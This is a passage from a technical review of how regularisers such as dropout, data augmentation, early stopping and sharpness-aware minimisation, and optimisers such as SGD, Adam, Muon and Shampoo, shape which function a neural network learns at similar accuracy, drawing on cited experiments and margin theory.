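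Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, tested how dropout affects the differences between networks trained from different seeds. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at nine dropout rates, with ten seeds for each. They computed the distances between each network's representations of 1,000 test images, and measured the consistency of two networks as the squared correlation between their distances. In the last layer, consistency was 44% without dropout and 64.7% with a dropout rate of 0.6.

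The paper's explanation is that dropout packs the images of a class more tightly together. Even without dropout, the networks arranged the class averages in much the same way (88% consistency) and differed mostly in where they placed individual images within a class. Tighter classes leave less room for such differences. At a dropout rate of 0.8, the class averages became less consistent (74%), and overall consistency fell again.

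This measure compares representations rather than answers, and moderate dropout also raised test accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden-layer dropout changes the learned function when accuracy is equal.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of its inputs, such as cropped or recoloured photographs, while keeping the original labels. Weight decay ranks the functions that fit the data, whereas augmentation rules some of them out by adding examples they don't fit. If we add copies of the two-input examples in which b is a random number but the right answer is still 10a, only the weights (10, 0) fit both the originals and the copies. Augmentation is close to changing the data, and its effect depends on which alterations the designer chooses.

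Hermann and colleagues measured such a change in ResNet-50. Their 1,200 test images each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People tend to classify by shape, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify by texture. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

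| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 76.6% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 76.9% | 25.8% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 76.8% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 75.9% | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| + larger crops | 73.5% | 48.7% | 30.9% |
| + more frequent alterations | 72.0% | 55.2% | 30.4% |
| + three times as many epochs | 71.1% | 62.2% | 30.5% |

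ImageNet accuracy is nearly constant across the first three rows, but shape bias rises by 11 points and accuracy on sketches by almost 7. This is good evidence that augmentation can change the function a network learns even when ImageNet accuracy stays about the same. The larger shifts in later rows come with a drop of several points in ImageNet accuracy, and only the last two networks classify by shape most of the time.

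One major change of architecture had a much smaller effect. When Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different positions, shape bias fell from 23.2% to 20.2%. Shape bias varied more across other architectures, from 11.2% for VGG16 to 28.2% for AlexNet, but those two networks also differed by 15 points in ImageNet accuracy.

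The effect of augmentation can also be mistaken for an effect of the training objective. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training on labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation and training set-up, shape bias reached 40.4%. That network reached 76.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 75.8% from ordinary training.

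In the experiment on 16 classes, higher learning rates also led to more answers based on shape, although accuracy depended mostly on the product of learning rate and weight decay. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness of larger steps may act like noise added to the images.

*Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (Hernández-García and König, 2019) reports that networks trained with augmentation alone adapted easily to new architectures and amounts of data, while weight decay and dropout needed retuning. This may be because augmentation acts on the inputs, so its effect depends less on how a particular architecture turns weights into functions.

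### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, usually when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The function it returns depends on what the network learns first. That function may not fit the training data fully, so strictly speaking, early stopping doesn't select among functions that fit the data.

In a linear model that starts with zero weights, gradient descent covers a share

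1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ

of the distance to the final weight along each direction after t steps, where s is the mean squared size of the inputs along that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 steps cover 99.5% of the distance where s is 1, but only 5% where s is 0.01. Stopping at that point suppresses patterns that vary little from one input to another, much as weight decay does. The two-input model has only one direction in which the inputs vary, so stopping early just gives a smaller multiple of (2, 4).

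Deep networks also tend to start with simple functions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, trained a large network on ten points along a parabola and found that its function started near zero everywhere and gradually became more complex. In the experiment by Mehrer and colleagues, the representations of networks trained from different seeds were most consistent after the first epoch and then diverged until about epoch 50. Stopping training early would have made the networks more alike, but also less accurate.

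A function that is simple in this sense isn't necessarily closer to human vision. In one of Hermann and colleagues' networks, answers based on texture peaked very early and then became less common. The last two rows of the table above come closest to a comparison at equal accuracy. Training for 270 epochs instead of 90 raised shape bias by 7 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9. But these were two complete runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, rather than one run stopped early.

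### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights whose surroundings also have a low loss. Each update starts by moving a distance ρ uphill from the current weights w, along the gradient g, to the point w̃ = w + ρg/‖g‖. SAM then computes the gradient at w̃ and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w̃)

One could also call SAM an optimiser, since it changes the update rule without adding an explicit term to the loss. SAM makes no real difference in the two-input model, where every perfect fit is equally sharp, but it can matter in networks with several layers.

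Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM helps networks learn features that SGD neglects. They identify two reasons:

- SAM gives the training examples more equal influence. With cross-entropy, an example's influence is proportional to the gap between its predicted probability and 1. Suppose the uphill move lowers one example's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 and another's from 0.6 to 0.5. The second example then has 10 times the influence of the first, instead of 40 times.
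- SAM slows the learning of features that the network already uses well. The updates to a feature are proportional to the weight that the last layer gives it, and the uphill move lowers this weight most for the features that best predict the label.

Springer and colleagues tested this on datasets in which two features both predict the label, one easier to learn than the other. They measured how well a new linear classifier could read each feature from the trained network's last hidden layer, using images in which the two features were unrelated. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, test error was 4.7% with SGD and 4.3% with SAM, but SAM reduced the error in reading the harder feature from 20.9% to 15.1%. On images that combine a handwritten digit with a small photograph, both methods had almost no test error, but SAM reduced the error in reading the photograph's class from 12.7% to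 10.2%. On the other two datasets, the gains for the harder feature were small compared with the variation between seeds.

The networks thus differed internally despite nearly equal accuracy, but their outputs may still have relied on the easier feature. Hermann and colleagues found such a gap between internal features and outputs in AlexNet. A linear classifier could predict shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and texture with only 65.6%, yet AlexNet itself classified images mostly by texture.

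### A controlled comparison with matched seeds

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared several regularisers by training ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with ten seeds per condition. Each seed had the same initial weights and order of examples in every condition. The table shows average test accuracy and the disagreement rate between seeds within each condition. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the networks trained on it were pretrained.

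| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disagreement | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added regularisation | 72.0% | 28.2% | 50.3% | 38.5% |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 28.1% | 50.3% | 38.4% |
| SAM | 79.4% | 16.8% | 53.7% | 34.4% |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 12.1% | 50.8% | 54.4% |

Weight decay hardly changed either figure, but it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.186 to 0.174 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.257 to 0.202 on TinyImageNet. One would expect this if it mainly limited the size of the outputs. Weight decay could still have changed the answers, because the disagreement rates compare networks only within each condition. Networks trained with it might agree with one another as often as networks trained without it, even if the two groups consistently chose different labels for some images. The penalty was also weak on CIFAR-10.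 At a learning rate of 0.001, it shrank the weights by only one part in two million per step, or about ten times that if the optimiser used the usual momentum.

SAM improved accuracy on both datasets, so the models being compared differ in accuracy too. On TinyImageNet, disagreement fell roughly in line with the error rate, which suggests that predictions matched across seeds more often mainly because fewer of them were wrong.

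Augmentation on TinyImageNet is the most informative case. It barely changed accuracy but raised disagreement between seeds by 16 points, so the augmented networks can't simply be another sample of the functions learned without regularisation. However, they reached only about 71% accuracy on the training images, while the unregularised networks reached almost 100%. Some of the extra disagreement may therefore come from incomplete fitting, and longer training might have reduced it.

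### Do regularisers all control the same thing?

One could accept all this and still object that regularisers mostly control a single quantity, such as smoothness, and so produce variants of one function. Dherin and colleagues make a strong case for this. They define a network's geometric complexity as

(1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²

which is the average squared slope of its outputs with respect to its inputs, taken over N training examples. (The outputs here are the scores before the network turns them into probabilities.) In a ReLU network, the slope at any input is a product of weight matrices with some units switched off, so smaller weights tend to mean gentler slopes. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, geometric complexity fell as they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on each layer's largest stretching factor, or a penalty on steep regions of the loss. Adding noise to the labels also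 lowered it. The idea of a margin is closely related, since a gentler slope means that an input has to change more before the label does.

But regularisers that lower geometric complexity needn't all select the same function. For a linear model with one output, geometric complexity is the sum of the squared weights, so the two-input example is easy to check.

| Regulariser | Weights | Geometric complexity | Answer for a = 1, b = 0 |
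|---|---|---|---|
| Faint weight decay | (2, 4) | 20 | 2 |
| Faint dropout of a and b | (5, 2.5) | 31.25 | 5 |
| Augmentation that randomises b | (10, 0) | 100 | 10 |

All three functions fit the original data perfectly. Augmentation selects the steepest, because it removes the slope in one direction and the slope in the other has to be larger to compensate. Something similar probably happens with images. Training with colour distortion discourages a network from responding to changes of colour but not of shape, and a single average of its sensitivity over all directions can't show the difference.

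Evidence from real networks also counts against explaining regularisation by a single quantity. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) cites earlier ImageNet experiments in which cropping and colour changes affected some classes differently from others. Dherin and colleagues left augmentation out of their main experiments to study each influence separately, so their results don't cover augmentation, the regulariser with the best evidence of changing a network's answers at equal accuracy.

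Mason-Williams and colleagues challenge the related idea that regularisers work by finding flatter regions of the loss. On CIFAR-10, measures designed to ignore simple rescaling of the weights showed that networks trained with weight decay, augmentation or SAM were all sharper than the unregularised ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of these measures automatically shrink as the training loss approaches zero, and the unregularised networks had almost no training loss.

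The objection is therefore fairly convincing for weight decay and other general penalties on weights or slopes, because there is little evidence that they lead to different answers at equal accuracy. It fails for data augmentation, which can make a network rely on different features of the image without changing its test accuracy.

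## How the optimiser changes the solution

An optimiser adds no term to the loss, so it can only influence which of the functions that fit the training data a network learns through the path its steps take. For simple models, theorists have worked out which solution those steps reach.

### Three update rules

Let w be the weights, g the gradient of the loss and η the learning rate. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

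w ← w − ηg

SGD does the same with the gradient from a small batch. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and computes

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

separately for each weight. The stability constant ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in the software library PyTorch, prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the weight moves by about η however large or small its gradient is. Theorists therefore often simplify Adam to sign descent, w ← w − η sign(g), which is the equal-steps rule from the two-input example.

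Muon, a newer optimiser from 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix W. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and splits M into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are patterns of inputs, the columns of U are patterns of outputs, and Σ holds the strength of the link between each pair. Muon sets all the strengths to one:

W ← W − η UVᵀ

In practice it approximates UVᵀ with a faster calculation, and users often leave the weights that don't form matrices to Adam.

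All three rules (with Adam in its simplified form) take the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest. They differ in the norm they use to measure that size.

| Norm | Size of a step | Steepest step | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Square root of the sum of squared changes | −g/‖g‖ | Gradient descent |
| Maximum | Largest change in any one weight | −sign(g) | Simplified Adam |
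| Spectral | Most that the change can stretch an input vector | −UVᵀ | Muon |

Under the maximum norm, for example, moving every weight by η is no larger a step than moving just one by η, so the steepest step moves them all.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gradient contains two patterns. In the stronger one, both inputs rise together. In the other, which is a third as strong, one input rises as the other falls. A gradient descent step contains both patterns in the same ratio as the gradient. Sign descent takes a step with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which contains only the stronger pattern. Muon takes a step with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains both patterns equally.

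Gronich and Vardi (2026) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that full Adam fits this scheme only approximately, because its step is a ratio of two averages taken over different periods. They also cite the observation that Shampoo, an older matrix-based optimiser, takes the same steps as Muon if Shampoo's memory of past gradients and Muon's momentum are both switched off.

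### Margins on separable data

The choice of norm has a precise effect on linear classifiers. A linear classifier answers "yes" if its score, a weighted sum of its inputs, is positive. If the data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly, training with logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction determines the answers.

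The margin of a classifier is its lowest score on any training example, divided by the norm of the weights, where a score is positive if the example is classified correctly. Theorists proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest margin under the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without ε tends instead to the direction with the largest margin under the maximum norm.

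A single training example shows the difference. Suppose its features are (2, 1), its answer is "yes", and both optimisers start from zero weights. The gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), while sign descent moves them along (1, 1).

| | Weights along (2, 1) | Weights along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean margin | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Maximum-norm margin | 2.5 | 3 |
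| Score for a new point (1, −1.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both classifiers get the training example right, and each has the larger margin under its own norm. But they give opposite answers for the new point.

In the two-input regression example, the starting weights permanently affected the result. Here the weights grow until their starting values are negligible, so the optimiser determines the limit and the seed has no effect on it. Gradient descent approaches this limit very slowly, with the gap in margin shrinking only like 1/log t after t steps.

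The theorem for Adam requires every step to use the whole training set, the learning rate to decay towards zero but not too quickly, and the average of squared gradients to cover at least as long a period as the average of gradients. It also requires ε to be zero. Recent work has examined what happens when ε is positive and when batches are small.

With a positive ε, Adam eventually reaches the Euclidean solution. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates how long this takes. At first the gradients are much larger than ε, and Adam behaves like sign descent. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator. The step is then about ηm/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum and a larger learning rate. But the weight vector is already long by then, so turning it takes a lot of movement, and the tiny gradients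 move it slowly.

A rough calculation for the one-point example ignores the running averages and uses an ε of 10⁻⁸ and a constant learning rate of 0.001. The weights reach about (6, 6) after some 6,000 steps, when the gradients are about as small as ε. The weights then start to turn towards the direction (2, 1). The answer for the new point changes only when they pass about (18, 12), after roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. By then the loss is below 10⁻²¹.

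Fan and Szepesvári prove that this separation in time holds generally as ε shrinks. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the time until Adam's steps resemble gradient descent grows like the square of log(1/ε), but the time until the classifier gets close to the Euclidean solution grows like a power of 1/ε. If the learning rate falls like 1/t, the time to get close to the Euclidean solution grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. In their experiments on eight synthetic datasets, with ε at 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained once Adam's steps resembled gradient descent. For small ε, the maximum-norm result therefore better describes the classifiers that full-batch training produces in practice.

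Batch size is a more serious problem for the theorem, since almost nobody trains on full batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that Adam can lose its bias towards the maximum norm when each step uses a single example. With the full dataset, v averages the square of the overall gradient, so dividing the gradient by √v leaves little more than its sign. With single examples, v averages the squares of each example's gradient, so dividing by √v no longer cancels the size of the overall gradient.

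Baek and colleagues prove this for datasets in which all the features of an example have the same absolute size, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). In that case √v is nearly the same for every weight, so Adam scales all the steps by about the same factor and tends to the Euclidean solution. For other datasets the limit depends on the data. By contrast, at any batch size, SGD tends to the Euclidean solution and sign descent with strong enough momentum tends to the maximum-norm solution. Describing Adam's implicit bias without giving the batch size is therefore misleading.

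In *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge to?* (2021), Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart report a similar contrast for networks with many more weights than training examples. Training in small batches changed the solution reached by AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, but left gradient descent's solution essentially the same.

Gronich and Vardi extend the margin results to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. They prove that if the direction of the weights converges, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin. The margin is measured in the Euclidean norm for gradient descent with momentum, the maximum norm for Adam without ε, and a version of the spectral norm for Muon. A solution can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin, so in these networks the random seed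 can again affect the solution. The proof also requires a smooth activation function, so it covers ReLU only under a further assumption about training.

Their experiment suggests that the result holds more widely. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even digits, using 2,048 images and ten seeds, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Each optimiser achieved the largest margin of its own kind, with both ReLU and a smooth activation. However, they didn't measure how many new digits the networks would label differently.

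### Straight and bent boundaries

You also can't tell from a difference in margin which features a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) work out a case in which the optimiser changes those features too. One class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane. The other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. The best boundary bends around the cluster on the left.

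They prove that in a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent leads to a straight vertical boundary and sign descent to a bent one. Consider a hidden unit that votes for the right-hand class and whose weights point up and to the right. Its gradient step points in a more nearly horizontal direction than the weights do, so gradient descent gradually turns the unit until it is horizontal and ignores height. Sign descent moves both coordinates by the same amount, however small the vertical part of the gradient is, and the unit ends up pointing diagonally. Written as rules for choosing the right-hand class, the two results are roughly

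- gradient descent: x₁ > 0
- sign descent: 3x₁ + |x₂| > 0

These rules give different answers at (−0.1, 0.6), for example.

The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that is linear in the output. Vasudeva and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the output weights fixed but used 5,000 examples, cross-entropy loss and full Adam, and the networks learned the same two kinds of boundary. At a similar training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. This is fairly clean evidence that two optimisers can lead to different functions with almost equal accuracy, although it comes from a toy problem.

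They then tested whether Adam also makes networks rely less on spurious features, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere. In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner and images of 1 and 2 had a green one, but the test images had the colours swapped. In another task, called Dominoes, each image showed a 0 or a 1 above a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. The table gives the accuracy on Dominoes for the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle.

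| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes with the digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Dominoes after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

In the patch task, the SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images and the Adam network on 84%, in line with the theory. On Dominoes, both networks relied mostly on the digit, but the last row shows that both had also learned a good deal about vehicles, and that the Adam network had learned more.

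Adam also did better than SGD on the worst-performing group in four standard benchmarks, including one of bird images whose backgrounds usually match the bird's habitat. But its average accuracy on these benchmarks was slightly higher too, and on a synthetic task with yes-or-no inputs it reached 97.9% against 89.6% for SGD. Adam may partly have learned the tasks better, so these results don't show that the optimisers select different functions from among equally good ones.

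Learning a richer set of features isn't always an advantage. Vasudeva and colleagues note that a bias towards simple functions can help on ordinary test data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports an experiment on digit images with a single spurious pixel, in which the ranking of optimisers changed with the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, SGD concentrated on the digit and beat both Muon and Adam. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better because it learned both features at once. How evenly an optimiser learns strong and weak features seems to carry over between tasks, but whether this improves accuracy depends on which feature is useful.

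### Three optimisers at nearly the same error

Cortesi and colleagues come closest to a comparison at equal accuracy. They trained networks to predict the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days' volatility. They used four architectures (a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM, which reads the days in order) and trained each with SGD, Adam and Muon. They ran each of the twelve combinations with 13 seeds and compared the predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. The average errors ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1.

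The table compares Adam with Muon, using the ratio and the stricter ratio defined earlier. A value of 1 means switching optimisers changed the predictions no more than rerunning one of them. Brackets give 95% intervals. The last column gives the stricter ratio for the separate runs with matched initial weights and example order.

| Architecture | Ratio | Stricter ratio | Matched starts |
|---|---|---|---|
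| Fully connected | 2.08 (1.81–2.39) | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) | 7.8 |
| Convolutional | 1.38 (1.29–1.48) | 1.22 (1.05–1.42) | 1.8 |
| LSTM | 1.39 (1.24–1.56) | 1.33 (1.18–1.51) | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 1.13 (1.04–1.22) | 1.08 (0.89–1.31) | 1.0 |

The first ratio exaggerates the effect for the fully connected network, because its Muon runs were unusually similar to each other. Subtracting the seed noise from the squared distances, as described earlier, gives a fairer comparison. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the average Adam function and the average Muon function about 0.025 apart for the transformer and 0.040 to 0.048 apart for the other three architectures. The typical forecast error is 0.63 in the same units.

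The matched runs are the strongest evidence in the study. They compared every pair of optimisers on each of the four architectures. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, runs with different optimisers diverged 1.3 to 7.8 times further than repeated runs of either optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon on the transformer, where changing the optimiser changed the predictions no more than changing the initial weights did. The transformer's Adam and SGD runs, however, diverged 1.7 times further than repeated runs.

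These differences are repeatable but modest. In the matched runs, changing the optimiser shifted the predictions by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, and the errors under the two optimisers had a correlation of at least 0.986. Accuracy barely shows the differences, because the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. For the fully connected network, SGD and Adam gave error sizes within 0.00002 of each other but predictions 0.059 apart.

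Small differences in predictions can have larger effects once people act on them. Cortesi and colleagues ranked stocks by predicted volatility and simulated a portfolio of the most volatile fifth, rebalanced daily. Two fully connected networks with almost the same return relative to risk replaced 16.3% and 10.5% of the portfolio per day. No optimiser consistently led to less trading. SGD did for the convolutional network and the LSTM, and Muon did for the fully connected network, so the effect of the optimiser depends on the architecture. (The simulation included years the networks had trained on, so it illustrates how the decisions differ and says little about profits.)

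Two features of the study limit what one can attribute to the optimiser. First, the study tuned each recipe separately. For the fully connected network, Adam and Muon had the same learning rate, but weight decay was 0.01 for Adam and 0.91 for Muon, so part of the largest effect in the table may come from regularisation. Second, one matched recipe, the convolutional network with SGD, trained for only 7 epochs, while Adam and Muon trained for 50.

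A simple linear model, which combines the average volatility over the past week, month and quarter, had a lower error (0.567) than any of the networks. The networks were therefore learning detail that the data barely supported. An optimiser probably has more influence with data this noisy than with clean photographs.

### Starting weights, learning rate and batch size

An optimiser's effect also depends on its settings and starting weights. In the two-input regression, gradient descent from (c, 0) gives an answer of 2 + 0.8c for the new input a = 1 and b = 0. This is the earlier answer of 4.4 when c is 3, but 2.02 when c is 0.03, so small starting weights barely affect the answer. The data determine the weights in only one direction, and gradient descent leaves the component of the starting weights in the other direction unchanged.

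Large networks have many such directions. Nonnenmacher and colleagues show that the size of the initial weights changes which solution a heavily overparameterised network reaches and can make its test performance worse. This size can thus shift the average function a recipe produces, and the seed determines how a particular run differs from that average.

The learning rate η limits how sharply curved the loss can be where training settles. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so training can't stay there. For example, a learning rate of 0.05 excludes minima with a curvature above 40.

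Cortesi and colleagues tested whether such a limit affects the learned function. They trained a fully connected network with SGD, then continued for 20 epochs in three ways: with the same settings, with a tenth of the learning rate, and with twice the batch size. With the lower learning rate, the largest curvature rose to about 85, compared with 29 in the unchanged run, and the training error fell further. The network had evidently not settled at a fixed minimum before the learning rate was cut.

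With the lower learning rate, the network's predictions were 0.055 away from those of the unchanged run. This is about the distance between the Adam and Muon runs of the same architecture, so changing one optimiser setting can affect predictions as much as changing the optimiser. But this result comes from a single network, which also fitted the training data more closely at the lower learning rate. Curvature changed even more in the convolutional network trained with SGD, while in several Adam and Muon networks it changed only slightly or in the opposite direction.

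Doubling the batch size moved the predictions by 0.024. With the number of epochs fixed, it also halved the number of steps, so the cause could be the smaller number of steps, the less noisy gradients, or both. Pascanu and colleagues summarise earlier findings that networks trained in small batches generalise better than networks trained on the whole dataset at once. The traditional explanation is that noisy gradients prevent training from settling in narrow minima. However, researchers dispute whether the width of a minimum is well defined, since rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function.

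### Designing optimisers for their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimisers mostly by speed, a habit inherited from problems with a single lowest point. They conclude from such results that researchers should instead design some optimisers for the kind of solution they reach, even if training becomes slower. Such optimisers would be especially useful to someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model and can no longer change its architecture.

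One of their examples is sparsity, where most weights are close to zero and can be deleted with little effect. An existing method achieves this by writing each weight as a power of another number, which makes small weights change very slowly. Pascanu and colleagues point out that multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size does the same thing without changing the network. The earlier two-input model is a simpler case, in which writing the first weight as 3u had the same effect as making its steps nine times larger.

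The paper also discusses an objection based on this equivalence. If writing the weights differently can achieve whatever a new optimiser can, there may be no need to put the bias in the optimiser. The paper accepts the premise but replies that some biases take less effort or fewer resources to build in one way than the other. The equivalence also means that the optimiser alone doesn't determine a network's bias towards particular functions, because the same optimiser has a different bias when the weights are written differently.

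Pascanu and colleagues ran experiments on forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network learns new ones. Shampoo accounts for some of the interactions between the gradients of different weights, which SGD and Adam ignore when they scale each weight's step. Pascanu and colleagues reason that this avoids unnecessary changes to the weights, so that the network represents a task in fewer dimensions and later tasks interfere with it less.

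To test this, they trained small networks with one hidden layer in turn on three versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They used SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately) and Shampoo, tuned each one, and gave all three the same initial weights in each of ten trials. After the third task, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy across all three. In the networks with 100 hidden units, which they examined more closely, the Shampoo representation also had a lower effective rank, which means its activations varied in fewer independent directions.

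In a second test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it still classified some of the earlier digits correctly.

This supports the claim that optimisers can change more than speed, since training on each task stopped when test error was lowest and the networks differed mainly in what they retained. The link to rank is less certain, because the experiments show that low rank and less forgetting occurred together but not that one caused the other. Matrix-based optimisers also don't always lower the rank. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* compares Muon with Adam on networks whose architecture guarantees that they respond consistently when an object rotates or moves. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional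 shapes, Muon produced higher-rank weights and representations, and better accuracy, than Adam in every architecture tested. Muon and Shampoo are closely related, so their different effects on rank probably come from the task, the architecture or the tuning.

### Tuning and scale

Someone who thinks the architecture matters most could reply that these effects come from small or badly tuned networks, which is partly right. When ε is much larger than all the gradients, Adam approaches gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. A search over a wide enough range of settings could therefore make the two optimisers behave almost identically.

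But people tune for accuracy, and networks with equal accuracy can still compute different functions. After separate tuning, the volatility networks had nearly equal error, but their predictions still differed by more than seed noise. In the one-point example, changing the learning rate affects how fast the weights grow but never turns (1, 1) into (2, 1). Raising ε far enough would remove the difference, but accuracy on the training example gives no reason to raise it, since both classifiers get that example right.

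The optimiser's effects might fade as models grow, but this is harder to assess. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes evidence that large models tend to learn similar internal representations when trained from different seeds, and sometimes even with different architectures, data or objectives. The same might be true of models trained with different optimisers. But the paper treats the exact sense in which the representations are similar as an open problem, and two networks with similar representations can still give different answers.

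There is also a theoretical reason to expect the optimiser's effect on the margin to matter less in very large training runs. The margin results describe what happens when a model keeps training after it fits every training example, and a model that sees most of its data only once never reaches that point. The optimiser also affects how evenly a model learns strong and weak features, but this effect arises earlier in training, so it could persist in very large runs.

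*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon, Adam and SGD produce features of systematically different quality even with the same architecture and training budget. This is evidence that the differences don't come only from unequal training effort. Establishing whether they fade in larger models would take the same comparison at several model sizes, with repeated seeds at each. Adam and Muon match closely on the volatility transformer, but that model has only two layers, so the result is no guide to large models.

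## What the architecture contributes without gradient training

Comparing two optimisers on one architecture shows only how their biases differ. To find out what the architecture favours without an optimiser, an experimenter can draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise discard it and draw again. The networks kept are a random sample of all the weights that fit the training data. If they do as well on the test set as trained networks, the architecture is enough to explain why trained networks generalise, but if trained networks do better, the optimiser must be improving generalisation.

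### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this procedure "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 or of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network of this size can classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee accuracy on new images. But the random networks that fit the training images did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

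Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis. They suggest that, of all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly, so almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well. On this view, good generalisation comes mainly from the architecture, and the optimiser's bias is secondary.

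Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within narrow bands of normalised loss. A ReLU network that gets every training image right can lower its loss just by scaling up its weights, so they rescaled each network's layers to a standard size before computing the loss. In slides from a talk, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bands, because most random networks that fit the training images have a high loss. The bands may therefore hide part of what the optimiser contributes, since its bias could be exactly a tendency to reach low normalised loss.

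### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, which is that the original result depended on SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with random sampling, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for random sampling. With a standard initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random sampling hardly changed.

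The scale of the weights doesn't affect random sampling, because doubling all the weights in one layer of this network doubles its output scores without changing its answers. Scale does affect SGD, because with cross-entropy an example has less influence on training as the network grows more confident of the right answer. Large starting weights put the correct class's score far ahead of the other. At a lead of 20, an example has about two billionths of its full influence, so SGD practically stops once the network classifies every training image correctly. The original experiment had compared random networks with networks that had stopped training too early.

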